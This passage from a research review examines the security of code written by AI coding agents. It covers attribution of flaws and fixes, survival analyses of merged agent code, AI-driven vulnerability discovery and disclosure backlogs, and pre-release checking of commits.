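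Newer work uses pull requests that agents opened themselves, which makes attribution more certain. Much of it draws on AIDev, a public dataset whose curated part contains 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests from AIDev for "security smells", patterns that often go with a vulnerability but don't prove one. They used an AI model as the judge, along with manual analysis, and found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests.

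Of the smells, 82.3% concerned supply-chain integrity, meaning whether a project can be sure that the outside code it downloads is the code its developers intended. Such a smell becomes dangerous if someone tampers with the outside code. Hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the program, made up nearly all of the critical smells.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with a matched set by people, 37,623 in all, from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents' code was less likely to contain a security smell, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 10% of the human pull requests had a smell, about 6.5% of the agents' would. The agents hard-coded fewer credentials and less often used "eval", a command that runs text as code.

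This is the best evidence here against the idea that agents simply write worse code, but it covers only flaws that show up as a pattern in the added lines, so it excludes missing access checks.

*AI Code in the Wild* reports nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and attributes it to the models those projects shared. This result matters more for training than any overall rate. Zhao notes that attackers can find such a pattern once and then scan thousands of repositories for it. Defenders can do this too. If a model makes the same mistake in a thousand projects, people need to find only one instance to learn of the pattern, which could happen years before anyone finds the typical instance. How much this helps depends on how often agents' flaws are near-copies, and the study's classifier may have mistaken some widely copied human code for AI output.

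### Agents that repair flaws

Agents also leave traces in the commits that fix vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They searched the history of nearly every linked repository for signs of AI agents and matched the results to the commits the advisories cite, which are usually the fixes. In 448 advisories, a cited commit credited an agent directly. In another 21, the commit only added an instruction or configuration file for agents, which is no evidence that an agent wrote the fix.

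These 469 advisories include two from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. Their share of all reviewed advisories rose from 1.0% in 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% a month from July to September 2026. Claude appears in 68% of the directly credited cases, again partly because it tends to sign its work.

Fixes are a better guide to agents' current role than flaws are, because a fix is always recent and an agent's tag on it becomes visible with the next advisory. An agent's tag on a flaw isn't counted until someone finds the flaw. If agents now write about the same share of new code as they do of fixes, their share of newly disclosed vulnerabilities should keep rising for years, even if their code is no worse than other code.

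The advisories with agents' traces were about as severe as others from the same months, but the types of flaw differed. Missing authentication was more than twice as common (4.1% against 1.8%), as was server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests for them (11.1% against 5.4%). Cross-site scripting was half as common. Segal and colleagues did not trace who introduced the flaws. Agents may have been fixing flaws that agents had written, since missing checks are among their typical mistakes. Segal and colleagues also suggest that the projects that adopted agents early may simply differ from others.

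An agent's tag on a fix doesn't show that the agent wrote all of it or that the fix is sound. Some of the cited commits may be tests or copies of the fix for older versions. There is also no sign that agents' involvement sped up disclosure. Among advisories that reached GitHub through a project's own advisory, the median time from first publication to GitHub's review was 7.4 days for those with agents' traces and 6.0 days for others from the same months.

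### Hard cases

Suppose Claude safely writes the customer search described earlier, passing the surname to the database as plain data. The user then wants to search by part of a name, rewrites the line so that it pastes the visitor's text into the command, and commits everything together. The commit lists Claude as a co-author, although the user introduced the SQL injection flaw. The radar's last step is supposed to catch false attributions, but the investigating agents see only the repository, which never contained the safe draft.

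The reverse also happens when the agent writes the unsafe line and a person later renames a variable in it. Git blame then returns the person's commit, which has no AI signature. In this case the repository still contains the agent's version, so a careful search could find it, but a tool that stops at the last change will attribute the line to the person.

Sakib and colleagues found that people had introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys leaked in agents' pull requests. A study that attributed every flaw in an agent's pull request to the agent would be wrong about two thirds of these leaks. For training, we need to know what the model itself produced, and often we could learn that only from a log of the session.

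Moving code causes a different error. Suppose a person wrote the unsafe search in 2015, and in 2026 an agent splits a long file in two and moves the function to the new file unchanged. By default, git blame attributes every line in the new file to the agent's commit. The eleven-year-old human mistake then enters the data as a new AI-written one. Git has an option that looks for moved lines, but it fails if the agent also rewrote them. This error distorts the lifetimes measured for both groups by adding a short-lived flaw to the agents' record and removing a long-lived one from people's.

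The agent was shown the unsafe line and passed it on, though it did not write the flaw itself. When asked, Sun and colleagues' agents could identify most of the flaws they had copied, so an agent might well have caught this one. If the agent failed, it failed in reading code rather than writing it, so training the model to write safer queries would not necessarily correct the problem.

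## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Researchers have also tracked agents' code from the day it was merged, recording when and why it changed. Most of these studies measure line survival, which is how long a line of code stays unchanged. This can differ by years from the lifetime of a vulnerability.

A line of code that lasts may be good, or nobody may have looked at it. For example, the line in the customer search that pastes a visitor's text into a database command may stay unchanged for ten years if it works and nobody has a reason to edit it. A survival study would then count it among the most durable code in the project, although it has been vulnerable the whole time. If a developer instead reformats the file after a week, the line's survival ends but the flaw remains. If the flaw is a missing access check, there is no faulty line to track.

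### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows the share of lines still unchanged at each age. The standard way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each line only for as long as researchers observed it. Simply counting the unchanged lines at the end of a study would be misleading, because the youngest lines have had little time to change.

Suppose a study tracks ten lines of code. Developers change one of them when it is 10 days old, which leaves 90%. Three others are only 20 days old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation at that age. Developers change two of the remaining six lines when those lines are 30 days old. The estimated survival at 30 days is 0.9 × 4/6, or 60%. Counting the three young lines as survivors would give 70%.

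The hazard here is the chance that someone changes a line on a given day if nobody has changed it before. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human lines. If developers change 1 in 1,000 human lines a day and the ratio is 1.5, they change 1.5 in 1,000 of the agents' lines. After 180 days, they will have changed about 16% of the human lines and 24% of the agents' lines. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer. If the 95% confidence interval around the ratio includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

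### More fixes in the first months

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agents' lines with human lines in the same repository and sorted the later changes by purpose:

| Reason for the change | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
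| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |

Lines written by AI agents were replaced at about the same overall rate as human lines, but more often to fix bugs. By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. When the study ended, 75.8% of the agents' lines and 65.6% of the human lines were unchanged, but the agents' lines were newer on average, which probably explains part of that gap.

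The result for security fixes, which matter most here, is unclear, with an interval from 18% fewer to 75% more. Xia and Miller also ran a static analysis tool before and after each commit. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. We'd expect more warnings without clearly more security fixes if many of the flaws were still latent, but also if many of the warnings were false or there were too few security fixes to measure the difference.

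The results varied greatly between projects. Relative to human lines, agents' lines tended to be replaced about 6% sooner for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is only an association, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained 6% of the variation.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted fixes to whole pull requests instead of lines. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one in the same repository that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Many such pairs are unrelated, so they used an AI model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether the second pull request repaired something the first had introduced. They found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix,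 compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

In absolute terms, the difference is about one extra fix for every 75 pull requests. The method misses fixes made in other files, and the model makes some errors. When a researcher checked 60 of the pairs the model had accepted, 54 were real fixes. The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the fixing pull requests, but a person may have asked for the repair, so this doesn't show that the agent found the problem itself.

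More bug fixes can also reflect more activity overall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of pull requests inside a company, found that developers opened a bug fix within a week about five percentage points more often after an AI-labelled pull request than after others. But they also opened a new feature almost five points more often, and the difference between the two effects was well within what chance could produce. The study could not check whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier pull request, so its evidence is weaker than that of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who verified this link.

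### Five agents over 90 days

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that developers reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin and 11.5% of those by people. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

These rates are less certain than they look. Kraishan searched for revert messages in later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, so the method as described could also count reverts of someone else's change. The human and Codex rates also cover different mixes of projects. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, where all five agents together had 9,750 pull requests. The Codex rate covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other repositories, where developers may revert changes less often for reasons unrelated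 to Codex.

Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the original pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median churn, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. At those sizes, a single later commit would give a churn of 0.2 for Claude Code and 1.9 for a person. Without dividing by size, Kraishan found only a negligible difference in later commits between Claude Code and people.

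### How the choice of measurement changes the result

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that lines written by AI agents lasted longer than human lines in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 when they weighted every pull request equally. When they weighted every line equally instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The same researchers reanalyzed the data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to see how much such choices matter. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, called specifications, each with a different combination of choices. Half compared people's code with code from four agents that work under a developer's supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The other half compared people's code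 with code from Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks.

| | Agents' code lasts longer | No clear difference | Agents' code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 specifications. Copilot accounts for most of the difference. At any given time, its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories, while the intervals for the other three agents' hazard ratios included 1. Devin's result depended on how the researchers measured it.

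One of the choices is what to count. The researchers could give equal weight to each line, each pull request or each hunk, which is a block of consecutive added lines:

| Each of these counts once | Supervised agents, hazard ratio | Devin, hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Hunk | 0.83 | 1.56 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when measured per line, but not nearly as long when measured per pull request. The main reason for the difference is a single pull request that added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data. Developers changed only 4.8% of those lines, and without them Devin's ratio per line rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Both measures are valid, since the first describes a typical line and the second a typical contribution. The pull request is arguably the better unit for learning about an agent's habits,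 because one large contribution to one project is weak evidence of what the agent does elsewhere.

Another choice is whether to treat lines from the same repository as independent evidence. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check. An analysis that assumes independence counts that one decision as 128 separate signs that Devin's code doesn't last.

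Across all repositories, Devin's ratio per line is 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if the lines are independent. Allowing for lines in the same repository changing together widens the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89. This makes the standard error almost 50 times larger, so by this measure the 466,390 lines in the comparison provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

With the independence assumption, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared Devin with people across repositories clearly showed Devin's code changing sooner, while five clearly showed it lasting longer. Without the assumption, only three still showed it changing sooner. Rahman and colleagues then shuffled the labels at random, so that any difference between Devin and people had to be due to chance, and 35% of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" results.

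In comparisons within the same repository, no specification showed a clear difference between the rates at which Devin's lines and human lines changed. But only 31 repositories had both kinds of code, so a difference would have shown up reliably only if Devin's lines had changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are alike.

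### Which changes count as corrections

The finding that agents' code needs more corrections depends on how researchers classify each commit's purpose. For example, the message of the commit that restyled Devin's lines begins with "fix:", so a keyword rule classifies it as a bug fix. Two of the three AI models that Rahman and colleagues tried classified it as an improvement to existing code instead.

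They repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data with both methods. The hazard ratio for corrections was 0.68 with keywords first, meaning that agents' code needed fewer corrections, and 1.37 with labels from AI models, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Neither result was statistically significant.

The AI models' labels are more trustworthy here. Their agreement with human labels was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, roughly the same as the agreement between two people. The keyword rules scored 0.38. Xia and Miller's classifier, which combines rules with an AI model, scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so the failure of simpler rules doesn't refute their result.

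There is some evidence against it, though. After correcting for the AI models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that repairs made up about 24% of the commits that changed supervised agents' code, and about the same share for Devin's code and people's code. On balance, the studies, including the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted, suggest that agents' code from this period received somewhat more early corrections, but how many more is uncertain.

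Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent usually supplied the fix, which is compatible because they counted only verified fixes within 30 days, while Rahman and colleagues counted all later changes. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after merging. In a sample of 20 of these changes, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar ones, so a quick follow-up often continues unfinished work rather than fixing a newly discovered defect.

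### Months of follow-up and years of latency

Popescu and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, checked agents' code after three days, one week and three weeks. Even the longest of the studies covers little more than a year. Suppose that flaws in agents' code come to light on the 1,501-day curve fitted to human-written C and C++ projects. These are the shares of the flaws people will ever find that they would have found by the end of each follow-up:

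| Study | Follow-up | Flaws found by then |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | 2% |
| Kraishan | 90 days | 6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 5 months to about a year | 10% to 22% |
| Xia and Miller | up to 13 months | up to 23% |

The last figure applies only to lines merged on the first day. For code added steadily over the 13 months, it would be about 12%.

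Extending these studies would help, but most of the fixes they count are probably for problems other than latent vulnerabilities. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes in the first 30 days came in the first week. If fixes followed the 1,501-day curve, just under a quarter of them would come in the first week, because the discovery rate hardly changes within a month. A burst of early fixes suggests defects that show up as soon as people use the code, such as a crash or a wrong result. The post-merge studies measure these defects well, and an agent that causes many of them burdens a project even if its code is secure.

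These studies do not show how many vulnerabilities are in the lines that nobody has changed. Rahman and colleagues found that the supervised agents' code was more often in new files and test files, where lines tend to last longer anyway. The difference in survival between this code and human code remained after they allowed for this, but no study here measured how closely anyone had examined the surviving lines. Copilot's lines may last longer because they are better, because developers give Copilot simpler tasks, or because people are reluctant to change code they did not write. If people are reluctant to change it, its flaws would last longer too.

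## Whether automated bug-finding shortens the wait

In 2026 AI models found vulnerabilities that had been in widely used programs for 16 and 27 years. Such finds may suggest that flaws stay hidden longer than anyone had measured, but we'd also expect them if bug lifetimes were about to fall, because a better search tool has a large stock of old flaws to find when it is first used.

### What a better tool does to the averages

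Suppose developers add 20 flaws to a program every year. Ordinary testing finds ten of them after one year, and no existing method can find the other ten. After 20 years, the program contains 200 of these difficult flaws, aged one to 20 years. A researcher who studied the fixes would see only flaws that had lasted a year. Then a new tool starts finding half of the remaining difficult flaws each year.

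| Year | Flaws fixed | Average age when fixed (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 110 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 65 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 26 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.7 |

Developers make the same mistakes throughout, but the average age of the flaws they fix rises almost tenfold, then falls and settles at 1.5 years. This is higher than before the tool arrived, although the program is much safer. The average is higher because it now includes the difficult flaws, which last two years on average. Nobody found these flaws before, so they were missing from the records.

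Finding many very old flaws with an automated tool does not prove that hidden flaws live longer than they used to. The later years are more informative, because both the number of fixes and the age of the flaws should fall by then. The initial rise in age depends on the tool finding flaws that other methods miss. If it found the same flaws as ordinary testing, only faster, and lifetimes were exponentially distributed, the number of fixes would jump but the average age of the fixed flaws would not.

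### Fuzzing after 2016

Researchers have had one earlier chance to look for this pattern. Around 2016, open-source projects began to use fuzzers that record which parts of a program each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reach new parts. Developers combined them with sanitizers, which stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, so errors that would otherwise go unnoticed cause crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected average lifetimes to surge as these tools found old flaws, and then to fall considerably.

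One study compared the lifetimes of Linux's memory-related CVEs with those of its other CVEs, by year of fix, from 2011 to 2020, on the assumption that fuzzers mostly find memory errors. It found no significant difference between the two trends, and no surge followed by a fall.

One proposed explanation is that the surge may last for many years. Among the cases with known dates, four of the five longest-lived flaws were memory errors in Linux that had each lasted about 5,000 days. The kernel fuzzer Syzkaller had found two of them in USB drivers. A researcher had already reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017, and he reported another when he resumed the work in 2019. A different team then emulated USB devices and found more old flaws, which earlier techniques had missed, in kernel versions that others had fuzzed extensively.

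Another explanation is that most bugs found by fuzzers never receive a CVE number. Syzkaller had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but developers fixed many of the bugs before the next release, and nobody worked out whether others mattered for security. A flaw that a fuzzer catches a week after someone writes it would lower the average lifetime, but it is unlikely to enter a sample of CVEs, so the sample could hide the fall. It is less likely to hide the surge, because a flaw that has been in many releases is more likely to receive a CVE number.

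The comparison is also less clear because fuzzers find some flaws unrelated to memory, such as timing errors between processes. So the result is only weak evidence that fuzzing failed to shorten bug lifetimes.

Qu's Linux data include bugs without CVE numbers. About 60% of the bugs developers fixed in 2024 and 2025 were less than two years old, and 6.5% were more than ten. Qu concludes that developers are catching new bugs faster while also clearing a backlog. That fits the expected pattern, but data from a single period can't show a trend, and a constant discovery rate would also produce a mix of young and old bugs.

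### Old flaws found by AI

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a new model to search open-source software for bugs. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and wrote a report if it found any. Another copy then screened out trivial reports.

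The oldest flaw they describe is a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, the operating system whose vulnerability reports Ozment and Schechter counted. It allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine. It was found in a set of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Reports of flaws in OpenBSD had declined over the years while this one stayed in the code, so the decline partly reflected the limits of the methods people had for finding flaws.

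The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. A developer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would have trouble using it to do serious damage. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities.

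Anthropic picked these examples because they were striking, so we can't infer the average age of the model's finds from them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a larger scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the severe ones and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. The Hacker News (2026) reports 1,726 confirmed flaws, possibly because that count includes less severe ones.

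Other companies have had similar results. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) describes how Google used language models to write fuzzing programs for 272 C and C++ projects. The programs reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier fuzzing had not covered, and exposed 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities. One of them, in OpenSSL, may have been about 20 years old. Microsoft used more than 100 specialised AI agents on Windows's networking and login code and found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities, four of them critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

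These results mostly concern code that people wrote, and the types of flaw differ from those that testers find in agents' code. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. At the start of November, Anthropic's public list had about 95 CVE records from its programme. Roughly seven in ten were memory errors, and only five concerned logins or access rights, where agents often make mistakes. The list shows that models can also find missing checks, but it provides little evidence of how reliably they do so.

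The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities has surged. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and about 964 in September, according to figures from the security company Tenable cited by FOSS Force. These counts don't show how old the flaws are, and the number of CVEs had been growing for years before these models existed. So the counts are consistent with the first half of the expected pattern but don't confirm it.

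Opinions conflict on whether the flood of AI-prompted patches has peaked. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that it was subsiding. Five days later, an Anthropic security executive warned that the worst was still a few months away. Both could be right about different software. The history of USB fuzzing suggests that a better model could start another surge in a project that has just finished dealing with the last one.

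### From a candidate to a fix

A model's report is only a candidate until someone reproduces the flaw. The maintainers then have to decide whether it matters, write a fix and release it. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these steps on a dashboard, here as of 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
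| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings that reached them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 findings reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Between then and the later count, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, patching the 4,458 open reports would take almost four years, close to the average lifetime of a vulnerability before these tools existed.

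This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of the open reports are false alarms or problems that maintainers will decide not to fix, and Anthropic may miss fixes that projects release without an advisory. But patching does not appear to be speeding up. The dashboard listed 421 patches around the end of August, an average of slightly more than three a day before then, and the average since has been about three a day.

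Anthropic wrote in May that severe bugs took two weeks on average to patch. That average is too short because most of the reports had gone out only weeks earlier, and it left out bugs that had not yet been patched (right truncation). The same update says that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

People fix flaws faster when they own the code they are searching. Mozilla repaired its 271 flaws within one release. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower because they usually involve volunteers and private disclosure. In August 2026, it announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

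Much of the wait for users now comes after a flaw is discovered. Someone who wants to learn from the mistake can stop waiting once a reviewer confirms the flaw, even if no patch exists.

### How many of the reports are real

The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but maintainers apply a stricter standard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is not normally reachable. The figure also excludes nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers received, which were sent without this review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

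Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the programme's records about five months after it began. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The contractors had no stake in the projects, while maintainers know how people use the software and may also have reasons to play a flaw down. Garrity also notes that curl, a data-transfer tool, received five findings, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

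Garrity also found only 202 fixed entries in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard. He found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, which he takes as a reason to doubt the share of valid findings. That inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one. The gap between 202 and 421 is harder to explain. Schneier (2026) had earlier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not document. Anthropic has a reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It now publishes a fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that others can check later that it did not change the details, but the fingerprints can't confirm the totals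 in the meantime.

OpenSSL's account covers reports from everyone, including people who used much weaker tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the project says it received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Of slightly more than 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE. The others still took up experts' time, sometimes more than a real flaw would have, because showing that nobody can exploit something is often harder than showing that somebody can.

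Some projects have stopped paying for reports. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026), curl ended its reward programme because of poorly researched and sometimes invented reports, many of them AI-generated. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source programme on 1 October 2026 for similar reasons. If volunteers spend their days on false alarms, a real report may wait longer than it did before AI tools existed.

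Duplicate reports also take time to handle, but they are a sign that flaws have become easier to find. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company where he works, describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report. By contrast, outsiders rarely found the flaws in the zero-day collection that Ablon and Bogart studied. If several groups now scan the same programs with similar models, a flaw that one group keeps secret is more likely to be found by another.

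### Between the fix and the user

Users remain exposed until they install the fix. Sometimes a fix reaches a project's main development branch but not the released version that people use. Roi Nisimi, interviewed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), calls these cases backport gaps and looks for them systematically.

Companies must then find out which of their systems contain the faulty component, test the new version and install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites a half-life of 358 days for known flaws in third-party components, meaning that half were still there almost a year after a scan had identified them. Companies have good reason to take time over testing. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in a single week of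 November. Press reports tentatively linked these outages to rushed patching.

Late disclosure can add to the delay, because users may not know that an update matters for security. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied CVEs that appeared in the US government's database at least a year after the first sign of the flaw on GitHub. These made up 15.4% of the CVEs that showed signs on GitHub before appearing in the database. In a sample of 94, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619. Common causes were late reporting to the database, misjudged severity and a lack of active maintenance. The sample includes only slow cases, and the data end in July 2024, so the study shows how disclosure can fail rather than how long it usually takes.

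### Checking new code before it ships

Automated tools can shorten the life of existing flaws by scanning old code, and could stop new ones from becoming latent by checking each commit as it is made. Qu built a model called VulnBERT to check commits. It combines a neural network with 51 hand-written features, such as whether a change takes a reference to an object without releasing it. Qu trained it on Linux commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. By Qu's own measurements, it caught 92.2% of the commits that introduced bugs and raised a false alarm on 1.2% of the safe ones.

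Qu also reports that 98.7% of the alarms were correct. That is possible only if about half the commits in the test had introduced a bug, and in real development the share is surely lower. The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on it:

| Commits that introduce a bug | Bugs caught per 10,000 commits | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,610 | 60 | 99% |
| 10% | 922 | 108 | 90% |
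| 1% | 92 | 119 | 44% |

Even 44% would be a good result for a bug detector, but few bugs are vulnerabilities. If one bug in a hundred is a vulnerability, as the CVE counts for Linux suggest, then in the middle row a reviewer would check 1,030 alarms to find about nine vulnerabilities.

Truncation affects this test too, because a commit from 2024 counts as safe if nobody found its bug within about two years. The 92.2% therefore applies to bugs that people found quickly, and the model may do worse on bugs that would otherwise last a decade. Qu acknowledges that the model learns only from bugs people have found, and that it can't detect logic errors that leave no visible pattern in the code.

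As a demonstration, Qu ran the model on the 2006 netfilter commit, and it gave a 72% risk. The score was based on the commit appearing to remove the release call, when it actually only moved it, so the warning may have been right by accident. The commit also dates from the years Qu used to train the model.

An AI coding tool can check code even earlier, while writing it. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), a Claude model wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that invite security mistakes, and a second model reviewed each program. The first model then revised its code using the review, examples of similar vulnerabilities, and advice on how to avoid them. Surikov repeated this ten times with each of four models and counted warnings from two static analysis tools before and after the revision.

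The revision reduced the average number of warnings per program by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When the model was also given the tools' warnings, the reduction was 57%. The 42% is the fairer figure, because a model given the warnings could work directly on what determined its score. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, improved by only 9% without the warnings. Revisions also introduced a new type of warning in 15% to 22% of cases, so code repaired after a pre-release check needs to be checked again.

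Fewer scanner warnings doesn't necessarily mean fewer vulnerabilities, and scanners rarely detect the missing access checks and request limits that are common in agents' code. The early checks tested so far are best at stopping flaws with a recognisable pattern, which scanners could also find later. The same tools could supply a training signal, but it would miss the same kinds of flaws.

### Who scans what

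Defenders can scan code before releasing it, when attackers usually can't see it. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers did despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers. They also warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition. Attackers can search programs already in use and need only one exploitable flaw, while maintainers have to deal with every report.

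A fix can help attackers too, because it shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. Projects often develop a fix in private and announce it on an agreed date, but this gives users little protection if an agent can reconstruct the attack from a related discussion or code change. Users who take months to install updates are then more exposed than if nobody had found the flaw.

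Little-used software may not get scanned at all. Anthropic's scan covered projects that much of the internet depends on, and large companies can afford to scan their own code. Many of the short-lived AI-built projects that Deng and colleagues collected probably no longer have anyone reading bug reports. The researchers' AI audits found plenty of flaws in such code, but a confirmed flaw can stay unfixed indefinitely if a project has no maintainer. Sridharkumar and colleagues studied 94 slow cases, and in 22 of them they found a report of the vulnerability but no patch.

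## Which training signals reach a coding model, and when

Some evidence of a model's mistakes appears seconds after the model writes the code, and some appears only years later. The early evidence mostly shows whether the code works.

### How a model learns to write code

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real next token (a short piece of text or code) more likely. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for a coding model whose weights anyone can download. The training data, which end on 30 September 2025, include pull requests, code reviews and GitHub code in 370 programming languages.

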